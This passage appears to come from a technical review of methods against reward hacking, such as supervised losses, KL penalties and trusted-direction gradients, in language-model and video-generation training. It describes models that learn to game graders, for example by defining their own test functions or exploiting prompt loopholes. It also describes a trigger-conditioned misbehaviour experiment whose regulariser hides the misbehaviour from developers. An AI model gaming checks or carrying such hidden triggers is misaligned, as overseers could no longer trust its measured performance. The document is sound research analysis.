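RPO was slightly ahead every time. With 150 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 8 points, so neither direct comparison rules out a tie. In separate tests with the Gemma model, RPO solved 49.9% of school mathematics problems and DPO solved 45.3%, while the two methods were level on the standard version of a Python programming benchmark.

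The evidence on over-optimisation is indirect. It consists of a steady fall in the probability of preferred responses under DPO and a smaller fall under RPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimisation. That could be the cause if the lost probability goes to responses that the implied reward overrates, but the probability of preferred responses can also fall while the policy improves. Suppose the reference model gives a dataset's preferred answer a probability of 1%, other equally good answers 29% in total, and bad answers 70%. A policy that gives the preferred answer 0.5% and the other good answers 99.5% has halved the probability of the preferred answer and stopped giving bad ones.

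The DPO models easily beat their reference models. The supervised loss also raises the probability of preferred responses by construction, so this measure would favour RPO even if RPO did not reduce hacking. Tracking a gold reward through training would have been more informative.

The experiment also does not compare the supervised loss with a stronger KL penalty. Liu and colleagues tuned the weight on the supervised loss but used the recommended $\beta$ for each model in both methods. Perhaps DPO without the supervised loss would have done as well with a better $\beta$.

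### Accuracy on mathematics

In mathematics, the supervised term has less consistent effects. Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each problem in a standard training set, then compared several ways of learning from this fixed set of solutions. Two of the methods add something like a supervised loss to DPO. Reasoning Preference Optimization, which shares its abbreviation with Liu and colleagues' RPO, adds a log-likelihood term on correct solutions. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when a correct solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The table shows average accuracy over seven groups of mathematics problems.

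| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Supervised loss alone | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Reasoning Preference Optimization | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| Future Policy Approximation | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

The log-likelihood term lowered the first model's score by 2.6 points and made almost no difference to the other two. DPO-Positive helped one model, hurt another, and left the Llama model worse than before training. The effect also varied within a single model. Compared with DPO, Reasoning Preference Optimization raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school mathematics from 85.1% to 88.6% but lowered it on a harder set from 69.4% to 64.7%.

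Oh and colleagues' own method, Future Policy Approximation, has no supervised term. It estimates how training will change the policy and weakens the updates against an incorrect solution before its probability has fallen far, which reduces the interference between correct and incorrect solutions. It had the best average for all three models. A supervised loss on correct solutions counteracts the same interference, but apparently less well than weakening the harmful updates directly.

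Other researchers have mixed supervised and reinforcement losses during live training. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), by Lv and colleagues, treats both gradients as versions of one estimator and switches between them depending on how well the model does on a problem. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, trains with both losses at once and adjusts the supervised part so that it helps the reinforcement part. Both papers use demonstrations to teach the model solutions it would rarely find by itself. They report gains in accuracy, but with rewards that check the final answer, so they do not test whether demonstrations protect a policy from a bad reward model.

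### Demonstrations as a target for the reward

Rita and colleagues (2024) did set out to reduce over-optimisation with data, in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their method leaves the policy free to depart from the wording of the demonstrations. It scores a human demonstration with the reward model and trains the policy to match that score instead of exceeding it. For a prompt with demonstration $y_{\text{demo}}$, the policy minimises the expected value of

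$$\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{demo}})\big)^2.$$

In the earlier three-output example, suppose the demonstration is the good output, which has a proxy reward of 1. The loss is then 0 for the good output, 1 for the ordinary one, and 16 for the hack, which has a proxy reward of 5. The hack was the best output under the proxy reward and is now the worst, without anyone having to identify it as a hack.

Rita and colleagues report that the method performed about as well as carefully tuned baselines on three language tasks while reducing over-optimisation. However, it works only on hacks that score well above the demonstration, because a hack with about the same score adds almost nothing to the loss. It also gives the policy no incentive to do better than the demonstrations, even when the reward model is right. Still, the method may use demonstrations more efficiently than a supervised loss, which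 barely changes when the policy learns a rare hack outside the data. The squared difference in scores is computed on every output the policy produces, so a high-scoring hack adds to the loss as soon as it appears.

### Confining a hack to its training prompt

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of how a supervised loss affects reward hacking. The researchers studied why a behaviour learned under one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's request, often appears under others. They hypothesised that a model has a default persona, its usual assistant behaviour, which influences its responses under every prompt. On this hypothesis, training that changes the default persona affects behaviour under many prompts, while the effects of changing only a prompt-specific persona stay largely within that prompt.

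To limit the spread, they penalise changes in the model's behaviour when it has no system prompt. In one set of experiments, they taught two models to hack by supervised training on examples that exploit the stated test instead of solving the task. All the examples used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The regulariser was either a forward KL from the initial model or replay, an ordinary supervised loss on the initial model's own responses. The table gives the percentage of programming solutions that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

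| Model | Regulariser | Training prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Forward KL | 74.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 85.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Forward KL | 86.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 86.7 | 25.0 |

Replay worked about as well as computing the forward KL, as expected, since the two losses have the same average gradient. Both cut hacking under other system prompts by 70% or more. The regulariser never used those prompts, so this is evidence that a supervised loss on the initial model's outputs can suppress a hack well beyond the data it is applied to.

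Under the training prompt, however, neither regulariser reduced hacking, and replay was associated with more hacking in Qwen3-4B. This is a harsher test than reinforcement learning because the examples taught the hack directly, while in reinforcement learning the policy has to discover it first. But the results show that a network can fit the supervised data and keep the hack if something in the prompt lets it distinguish the two situations.

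In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the Llama model to misbehave when the system prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular date or code. Without a regulariser, the model also misbehaved in 28% to 49% of responses under other prompts, depending on the trigger. A forward KL regulariser reduced this to between 2% and 5%, while misbehaviour with the trigger stayed at around 60%. This could make hacking harder to detect, because a developer who tested such a model only without the trigger would see almost no misbehaviour.

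### A penalty under the default prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tested their idea in reinforcement learning, where the main result was a fall in hacking from 49.8% to 0.2%. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems from LeetCode. The grader gave full marks to correct solutions, but it had a loophole: it also gave full marks to any response that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. A response counted as a hack if it defined such a function and its solution was wrong.

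During training, the system prompt described an expert programmer. The regulariser was a reverse KL penalty on a second set of responses, which the policy generated without a system prompt. The table compares this penalty with an ordinary KL penalty on responses generated under the training prompt. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, and each figure is an average over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, prompt forbidding hacks | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding hacks |
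|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 | 44.0 | 49.8 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL penalty under default prompt | 44.2 | 44.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented hacking completely, so the case for the new penalty depends on accuracy. Models trained with the new penalty were 3 to 5 points more accurate under each of the four prompts tested, but under the training prompt the difference is well within the variation between runs.

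The two penalties may also have differed in strength. Zhao and colleagues varied the weight on their own penalty and found that 0.01 was enough to keep hacking below 1% under ordinary prompts. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy, towards the level of the ordinary KL penalty. They don't report results for the ordinary penalty at 0.01, where it might also have stopped the hacking and kept more of the accuracy.

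Researchers could make such comparisons fairer by bringing the two regularisers to the same KL, or to the same proxy reward, before comparing how much each policy hacks. They could do this by adjusting each regulariser's coefficient during training. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models adjusted $\beta$ in this way. It chose a target KL, then raised $\beta$ when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowered it when the policy was too close, by at most 2% at each step.

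The success of a weight of 0.05 is a little surprising, given that weights up to 0.1 failed in the experiments with language-model judges. By the same arithmetic as before, at 0.05 a response that scores one standard deviation higher can offset being about 500 million times less likely under the reference model. The penalty may have kept the policy from finding the exploit at all, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for their own penalty. The initial model never used the exploit in their tests, and training lasted only 200 updates. The penalty might be less effective in a longer run or against an exploit that is easier to find.

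These reinforcement-learning experiments used an on-policy reverse KL penalty and no fixed data, so the fall from 49.8% to 0.2% is evidence for choosing carefully where to apply a KL penalty. The data-based version would be replay under the default prompt, which Zhao and colleagues tested only in supervised training.

### Gradients confined to trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use clean data before reinforcement learning begins. They first compared how the model's weight matrices changed in a run that learned to hack and in one that didn't. The change to a matrix can be split into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. In the run that didn't hack, the main direction stayed similar between steps 20 and 80, with an average cosine similarity of around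 0.8. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, tries to prevent this drift. It trains the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and finds the $K$ main directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$G' = U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

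where the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions and $\Lambda$ weights them by their share of the change during the supervised steps. The policy can then learn from the reward only by changing its outputs along directions that clean training had already used.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model score without solving them. Deng and colleagues measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

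| Training | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

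Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, but it only delayed the collapse here. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which also favours flat optima, had the same effect. Exploiting a loophole in the prompt may itself be a flat optimum, since the same exploit works equally well on every problem.

The table makes the versions with five and ten directions look better than they are. They began hacking at about step 200, according to Deng and colleagues, and the last column seems to stop just before then, since two passes through the data take roughly 190 steps if the reported batch size counts individual responses. With one direction, the proxy reward hadn't reached the hacking level after 400 steps. Ordinary training reached a true reward of 0.505 before it collapsed, not far below the best result of 0.541, so a developer who could measure the true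 reward might do almost as well by stopping ordinary training early. The advantage of trusted directions is that the developer doesn't need to know when to stop.

This method depends on data more than the default-prompt penalty does, because the supervised steps determine which directions the policy may use. If the clean examples contained the same loophole, the trusted directions would probably include it. The method uses no supervised loss once reinforcement learning starts, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding one would have worked. Deng and colleagues, who describe the work as preliminary, also used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in every run, which is too small to test the KL penalty. The clean examples were already available, so they could have compared the two approaches with two more runs, one with a supervised loss on those examples throughout training and one with a much stronger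 KL penalty.

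## Video and image generation judged by people

Ye and colleagues trained the same video generators by reinforcement learning with a supervised loss, a KL penalty or no penalty, and asked people which videos they preferred. The language-model experiments did not include this comparison. Voters favoured the supervised loss every time, but the methods also differed in other ways, so the votes are weaker evidence about regularisers than they first seem.

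### The two baselines

The baseline with a KL penalty is FlowGRPO, which *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) introduced for generators based on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. In flow matching, a partly noised image is a weighted average of a clean image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards, adding no further randomness.

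Policy gradients need random actions with computable probabilities. FlowGRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the velocity so that the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution, so the KL penalty, as for diffusion models, is exactly a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the policy and the reference model predict. To save time, FlowGRPO generates training images in only 10 steps, compared with 40 for test images.

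Liu and colleagues are much more positive about the KL penalty than Ye and colleagues. They raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%, with little change in automated measures of image quality. With a well-chosen penalty, they matched the reward of unpenalised training and kept the image quality, though training took longer. They conclude that early stopping can't reproduce the penalty's effect. When they trained without a penalty on a reward model of human preferences, the images kept their quality but their variety collapsed.

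The baseline without a KL penalty is *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which omits the penalty because it made little difference in its experiments. Instead, it starts all the outputs for a prompt from the same initial noise, because different starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video. It also combines several reward models. Training the image generator FLUX on an aesthetic reward alone lowered its score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding a reward for agreement with the prompt raised the score to 0.687.

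### Training and voting

Ye and colleagues trained the 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generator for physical scenes such as driving and robotics. Both had already had supervised fine-tuning, and DDRL's supervised loss used real videos from the same dataset.

Each model was trained on two proxy rewards in separate runs. The VideoAlign reward was the average of three scores from a vision-language model, which rates a video's visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. The VBench reward was the average of five automated measures, such as smoothness of motion and consistency of the background.

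The test set had 1,044 prompts. Each trained model generated videos from the text alone and from the text plus an opening image. Two model sizes, two rewards and two kinds of input gave eight settings. In each setting, voters drawn from 15 researchers compared DDRL's videos with those of DanceGRPO, FlowGRPO and the base model before reinforcement learning. They saw two videos side by side in random order and picked the better one or declared a tie.

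They cast about 9,600 votes, or 400 per pairing if spread evenly over the 24 pairings. That would be enough to detect a lead of about 7 percentage points if half the votes are ties.

Ye and colleagues made choices that mostly favour the baselines. They spent over 15% of the project's roughly one million GPU hours on finding good settings for them. Both baselines showed severe reward hacking by 256 iterations, so the main comparison stopped at 128 and used weights averaged over recent training. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they also cut the learning rate for every method. They searched for FlowGRPO's $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.1, chose 0.01, and used the same value for DDRL without a separate search.

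### Rewards after 128 iterations

The table gives the mean proxy reward on the test prompts.

| Reward | Model | Input | Base | DanceGRPO | FlowGRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 2B | Text | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 |
| VideoAlign | 2B | Text and image | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 |
| VideoAlign | 14B | Text | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 |
| VideoAlign | 14B | Text and image | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
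| VBench | 2B | Text | 0.830 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| VBench | 2B | Text and image | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| VBench | 14B | Text | 0.820 | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.835 |
| VBench | 14B | Text and image | 0.813 | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.819 |

(For one VBench entry, the base model's 0.810, the paper prints the total of the five scores instead of their average.)

DDRL and DanceGRPO both raised the reward in all eight settings, and DanceGRPO raised it more in five. Voters nevertheless preferred DDRL's videos to DanceGRPO's in every setting, as well as to FlowGRPO's and the base model's.

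In several rows, however, the methods had reached very different rewards. DanceGRPO's 2-billion-parameter model had reached 0.715 on VideoAlign when DDRL's was at 0.604, and an earlier DanceGRPO checkpoint with a reward of 0.604 might have produced better videos. FlowGRPO's smaller model had not improved its reward. If its videos were worse than the base model's, the cause was something other than reward hacking, which would have raised the reward.

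The best evidence for DDRL in the video trial comes from comparisons in which two methods had nearly the same proxy reward. With the larger model, FlowGRPO and DDRL scored 0.128 and 0.134 on VideoAlign when given an image, and DanceGRPO and DDRL were within 0.001 of each other on VBench for both kinds of input. Voters preferred DDRL in all three cases.

DDRL's lead was smaller with the larger model, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the lower learning rate. The smaller lead would also be consistent with the idea that a supervised loss works through shared weights and so prevents less hacking in a larger network. The trial can't separate the two explanations because model size and learning rate changed together.

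### The split by sub-score

Ye and colleagues looked for signs of hacking by splitting the VideoAlign reward into its three parts. The table shows how each part changed from the base model with text-only input.

| Model | Method | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | DanceGRPO | −0.19 | +0.61 | +0.50 |
| 2B | FlowGRPO | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| 2B | DDRL | +0.07 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
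| 14B | DanceGRPO | −0.11 | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| 14B | FlowGRPO | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 14B | DDRL | +0.14 | +0.24 | +0.20 |

DanceGRPO's videos followed their prompts less well than before training, and Ye and colleagues read this as a sign of hacking. They describe its videos as over-coloured and over-stylised, which fits. But the reward was a plain average, and an average invites this kind of trade. Giving up 0.19 in one score for 1.11 in the other two is what a policy should do if the average is right. The sub-scores show that DanceGRPO made a trade, and only the votes can show whether it was a bad one. (Xue and colleagues avoided the question in their own video runs by training on the visual and motion scores alone.)

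The paper also describes DDRL as the only method to improve all three scores. This is true for the smaller model, but with the larger one FlowGRPO also improved all three, for both kinds of input. The paper's percentages are unreliable here too. It reports that DanceGRPO's text alignment fell by 16% with text input and 28% with text and image input, but the scores in its appendix give falls of 11% and 7%.

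### Votes after 256 iterations

In a separate test, Ye and colleagues trained a model with each method for 256 iterations and had voters compare its videos directly with the base model's. The figures are percentages of votes.

| Method | Preferred the trained model | Tie | Preferred the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 6 | 62 | 32 |
| FlowGRPO, $\beta = 0.001$ | 4 | 12 | 84 |
| FlowGRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 8 | 50 | 42 |
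| DDRL | 32 | 52 | 16 |

The baselines had higher proxy rewards than the base model but clearly worse videos, which is reward hacking. DDRL is the only method whose videos voters preferred to the base model's. Its lead may be less certain than the baselines' losses. All twelve percentages are even, as they would be if each row came from 50 votes. If so, DDRL won by 16 votes to 8, and chance could fairly easily produce that margin.

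The main comparison, made after 128 iterations, doesn't show the same thing about DanceGRPO. Every vote in it compared DDRL with another model, so nobody compared DanceGRPO with the base model directly. In seven of the eight settings, the base model lost to DDRL by a wider margin than DanceGRPO did. If preferences are at all consistent, DanceGRPO's videos were at least as good as the base model's in most settings, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account that DanceGRPO was hacking the reward at that stage.

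Ordinary over-optimisation could reconcile the two sets of votes, if DanceGRPO improved the videos up to around iteration 128 and ruined them afterwards. DDRL would still be the better method, since voters preferred it at both points, but part of its advantage would be that it doesn't have to be stopped at the right moment. A direct vote between DanceGRPO and the base model at 128 iterations would settle this.

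### Differences besides the regulariser

The 256-iteration votes also strongly suggest that something other than the regulariser was hurting FlowGRPO. Voters preferred the base model to FlowGRPO 84% of the time and to DanceGRPO 32% of the time. FlowGRPO's KL penalty is very weak at $\beta = 0.001$ and DanceGRPO has none, so the two should have done about equally badly if the regulariser were the main difference between them.

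No run changed only the regulariser, so other differences between the methods may have affected the results. FlowGRPO generated its training videos in 10 denoising steps, while DanceGRPO and DDRL used 20. DanceGRPO gave every video for a prompt the same initial noise. The methods also differed in their use of classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt by adding the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

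The number of steps seems especially likely to matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that 10-step samples are low in quality but argue that they are good enough to learn from. However, they showed this for still images. A policy trained on coarse, noisy videos might learn to generate in a way that suits 10 large steps but leaves blur or noise when it takes the 35 steps that Ye and colleagues used for testing. Ye and colleagues describe FlowGRPO's videos as blurry and jittering, which is consistent with this explanation.

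The same doubt applies to Ye and colleagues' most direct evidence against the KL penalty, a FlowGRPO run with $\beta = 0.1$, ten times the value in the main comparison. The KL stopped rising around the middle of training, but noise textures still appeared in videos from later checkpoints. They conclude that controlling the reverse KL is not enough, because the reference model is unreliable on the policy's unfamiliar inputs. That explanation may be right, but a KL that has stopped rising isn't necessarily small, and coarse sampling could have caused the textures without any failure of the reference model. A simple check would be to run DDRL with 10 steps and see whether the noise appears there too, which would rule out the KL penalty as the cause.

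In FlowGRPO, raising the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.01 halved the share of votes for the base model, from 84% to 42%. The other settings presumably stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the KL penalty restrains hacking in video generation, even though it didn't restrain it enough.

The missing experiment is simple. It would run the DDRL training program with the same 20 steps, guidance and learning rate, but replace the supervised loss with a reverse KL penalty at several strengths. A third version with neither would show how much hacking there was to prevent. Given how much computation went into tuning the baselines, two or three more runs with the smaller model would have been feasible.

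### The voters

Half of the voters had co-written the paper, and the other half didn't know about it. The voting was double-blind in that the website shuffled the videos and hid the results until the end. But anyone who had spent months looking at DanceGRPO's saturated colours or FlowGRPO's blur could often have guessed which method made which video. This could matter even if everyone voted honestly, because people who have come to see a certain look as a symptom of hacking will probably mark it down. Separate totals for the voters who weren't authors would show how large the effect was.

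Bias in the authors' own votes is unlikely to explain all the results. A preference of 84% to 4% is far too large to come from a few biased votes, and the outside voters would have had to disagree strongly with the authors to reverse the main results. But the bias could matter where the lead was small, as in some settings with the larger model.

The paper also makes a mistake in defining its voting measure, which is the difference between the two methods' shares of the votes. In its example, DDRL wins 40% of comparisons and loses 18%, but the paper gives the difference as 32 points instead of 22. The sign is wrong too, since the results tables use negative numbers when DDRL wins. These are probably slips in the writing, but readers can't check the totals without the underlying votes.

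The latest version of the paper, from 24 December 2025, still contains the mistake and has no run that isolates the regulariser's effect. NVIDIA's project page for DDRL adds no controls.

### Text in images, with synthetic data

The image trial is smaller but in some ways a better test. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text-recognition reward and regularised DDRL with synthetic images generated by the base model before training. They trained for around 300 iterations and chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy, so the methods have similar scores on the proxy reward. They also built DanceGRPO from the FlowGRPO code by removing the KL penalty and sharing the initial noise, so the baselines differ in fewer ways than in the video trial.

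The last column shows each method's lead over DDRL in the votes, in percentage points. The three columns before it are automated scores that were not used in training. CLIPScore measures agreement with the prompt, and the other two predict human preferences.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIPScore | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 1.13 | 0.865 | 0.321 | – |
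| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.837 | 0.309 | −53.0 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | 0.855 | 0.313 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0.865 | 0.320 | 0 |

DDRL achieved 92% of FlowGRPO's gain in text accuracy and kept the other three scores at about the base model's level. Voters preferred DDRL's images to FlowGRPO's by 22.1 points. The small difference in text accuracy seems unlikely to explain so large a lead, although reward hacking can develop quickly towards the end of a run.

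The two baselines had almost the same text accuracy, but the one with the KL penalty came 31 points closer to DDRL in the votes and did better on every automated score. The trial therefore supports both guards against reward hacking, since at the same proxy reward the KL penalty apparently prevented much of the damage and the supervised loss prevented more.

DDRL's win is surprising because, in theory, it has no advantage over a KL penalty when the data are synthetic. Something about how training proceeded must explain the win.

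The synthetic images often misspell their text, but they have detailed backgrounds, which Ye and colleagues credit with regularising the policy. This may work because the reward and the supervised loss train the same weights. The team trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, instead of the whole network. That leaves the policy less freedom to draw plain backgrounds for the reward while still denoising detailed ones for the supervised loss.

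The difference between DDRL and the baselines may also have other explanations. Ye and colleagues trained DDRL at a third of FlowGRPO's usual learning rate because it was more stable. If the baselines kept the higher rate, some of the difference could come from DDRL's smaller updates. The base model also generated the synthetic images in 40 steps with guidance, so they were probably better than its unguided samples. Training on them may have improved the policy's images whether or not it reduced reward hacking. Training on the same images with only the supervised loss would show how much they contributed.

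Voters didn't compare DDRL's images with the base model's, so the trial doesn't show whether people liked the images more after training. The automated scores suggest the images looked about the same as before, apart from the better lettering.

### Longer training and a cheaper loss

Ye and colleagues also varied DDRL itself, using the smaller video model and the VideoAlign reward.

| Version of DDRL | Iterations | Network evaluations per prompt | Text | Text and image |
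|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 128 | 160 | 0.604 | 0.177 |
| Standard | 256 | 160 | 0.627 | 0.180 |
| Supervised loss at one random step | 256 | 88 | 0.636 | 0.143 |

Doubling DDRL's training time added only 0.023 to the reward for text input, after a gain of 0.196 in the first 128 iterations, and voters liked the videos at least as much as before. DDRL therefore seems to level off while its videos are still good, at a reward well below the 0.715 that DanceGRPO had reached by iteration 128. A developer might reasonably want this, but it also means that nobody has seen how DDRL's videos look at a reward of 0.7. If they were as bad as DanceGRPO's, the supervised loss would mainly be limiting how far the reward can rise, and a stronger KL penalty might do the same.

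The version that uses less compute calculates the supervised loss at one randomly chosen denoising step instead of all ten. It works as well as the standard version with text input, but with an opening image the reward fell from 0.180 to 0.143, losing more than a third of the standard version's gain over the base model. Ye and colleagues consider the two versions equally effective.

### Merging supervised training with reinforcement learning

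DDRL already contains a supervised loss, so it might replace the separate supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. To test this, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Cosmos model for 20,000 iterations and then applied DDRL. They compared this model with one made by applying DDRL directly to the pretrained model, using the same dataset. The two models had similar VideoAlign rewards and similar denoising losses on the data (0.119 and 0.121).

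Skipping the fine-tuning stage saves a large amount of data, because a DDRL run uses fewer than 8,000 distinct videos. It saves less computation than one might expect, because generating videos for the reward model takes the most computation with or without that stage. The evidence is a proxy reward and a loss, both of which DDRL optimises directly, so a vote by human raters would be a useful addition.

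### Warning signs of hacking

Human votes are too slow and expensive for routine use, so Ye and colleagues suggest watching for three signs of hacking instead. These are a rise of more than 10% in the denoising loss on real data (discussed earlier), a steep rise in the reward, and a sharp fall in the reward's standard deviation.

The first is the most useful, but it isn't a fair way to compare DDRL with other methods. DDRL trains on that loss, so the loss could stay low even if the policy had learned to hack the reward. It is a more independent check for FlowGRPO and DanceGRPO, which never train on the data.

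The standard deviation looks like a less dependable signal. On the test prompts, the standard deviation of DanceGRPO's VideoAlign scores with the smaller model rose from 0.520 to 0.683 for text input, although this run had the largest gain in reward. The standard deviation of its VBench scores did fall, from 0.027 to 0.022. The signal may work better within a group of videos for the same prompt, where a policy that relies on one trick would get very similar scores.

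### Use in the released Cosmos model

NVIDIA used DDRL to train the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5, which it released. The model's technical report, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), describes 256 steps of reinforcement learning with VideoAlign as the reward and the denoising loss on the fine-tuning data as the regulariser. The batch size was 32, twice that of the research runs. The averaged weights from this run became the final post-trained checkpoint.

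The sum of the three VideoAlign scores rose from 1.23 to 1.74 with text input and from 0.24 to 0.45 with an opening image. None of the three scores fell, and text alignment with an opening image stayed at 1.57. Voters preferred the trained models' videos on average in every case, including when NVIDIA applied the same training to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The technical report credits the supervised loss with reducing reward hacking, but it compares the trained models only with the same models before this training. It therefore confirms that DDRL improves videos in practice, but doesn't show whether another regulariser would have done as well.

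By April 2026, NVIDIA's documentation for Cosmos-RL, its software for this kind of training, listed the program for both FlowGRPO and DDRL as deprecated and an algorithm called DiffusionNFT as supported instead. The documentation gives no reason, and a company may retire a training program because it is slow or awkward to maintain. Because the program covered both methods, its deprecation does not show which of the two regularisers NVIDIA thought better.

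## Later image-generation comparisons scored automatically

The DDRL team never ran a trial that changed only the regulariser. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*. They trained the image generator Z-Image with a single reinforcement learning method and compared five regularisers, including KL penalties and DDRL's supervised loss, using automatic quality scores instead of voters. DDRL did better than a strong KL penalty on one score, but the two methods pulled the generator towards different models, which may explain much of the gap.

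### Five regularisers on one generator

The training method was DiffusionNFT, which doesn't need the probabilities of the policy's denoising steps. It generates a finished image, scores it, adds fresh noise to it, and trains the network on the noisy version. Let $v$ be the velocity that leads back to the finished image, $v_\theta$ the policy's prediction of it, and $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of a recent copy of the policy. The loss is

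$$w\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-w)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm \kappa\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant and $w$ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for images that score better. When $w$ is above one half, the loss draws the prediction towards $v$ and makes the image more likely. When $w$ is below one half, it pushes the prediction away. The regulariser is an extra term in this loss.

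Zheng and colleagues used four rewards: GenEval, the human-preference models PickScore and HPSv2.1, and a combination of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. The table gives each method's DEQA score, a vision-language model's rating of image quality, with the reward in brackets. The default KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001 and the larger one 0.01.

| Regulariser | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Combined |
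|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default KL | 3.24 (0.938) | 3.71 (0.842) | 4.05 (0.377) | 3.87 (1.456) |
| Larger KL | 3.17 (0.952) | 3.47 (0.830) | 3.38 (0.350) | 3.51 (1.407) |
| DDRL | 3.64 (0.923) | 3.77 (0.814) | 3.41 (0.330) | 3.74 (1.384) |
| GARDO | 3.36 (0.758) | 2.47 (0.749) | 2.91 (0.271) | 2.71 (1.233) |
| Their own method | 4.33 (0.960) | 4.35 (0.830) | 4.46 (0.367) | 4.36 (1.431) |

DDRL beat the larger KL penalty with all four rewards, though only narrowly with HPSv2.1, and beat the default penalty with two. It also had the lowest reward of the three methods each time. Its reward gain over the original model was 98% of the default penalty's with GenEval, but only 70% to 78% with the other rewards.

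DDRL's lower reward probably isn't why it looks safer here, although a low reward usually has that effect because the policy has had less chance to hack. Without guidance, Z-Image scored only 3.02 on DEQA before training, and every KL-penalised and DDRL run improved on that. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered DEQA with all four rewards and lowered the reward with three of them. A penalty strong enough to bring the reward down to DDRL's level would probably have lowered DEQA further.

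The choice of quality score makes more difference. DDRL scored higher than the default penalty on MANIQA, another automatic score, with all four rewards. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, DDRL led only by 0.46 to 0.45 on MANIQA, while the default penalty scored 0.64 points higher on DEQA. Without votes, it's hard to know which score to trust. The paper also gives only one figure for each setting, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

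### Two different anchors

The stronger KL penalty probably made images worse because it pulled the policy towards a poor model. The policies in this experiment generate images without classifier-free guidance, and the penalty compares them with the original Z-Image, also without guidance. The original model's DEQA score is 3.02 without guidance and 3.92 at the strongest guidance setting tested.

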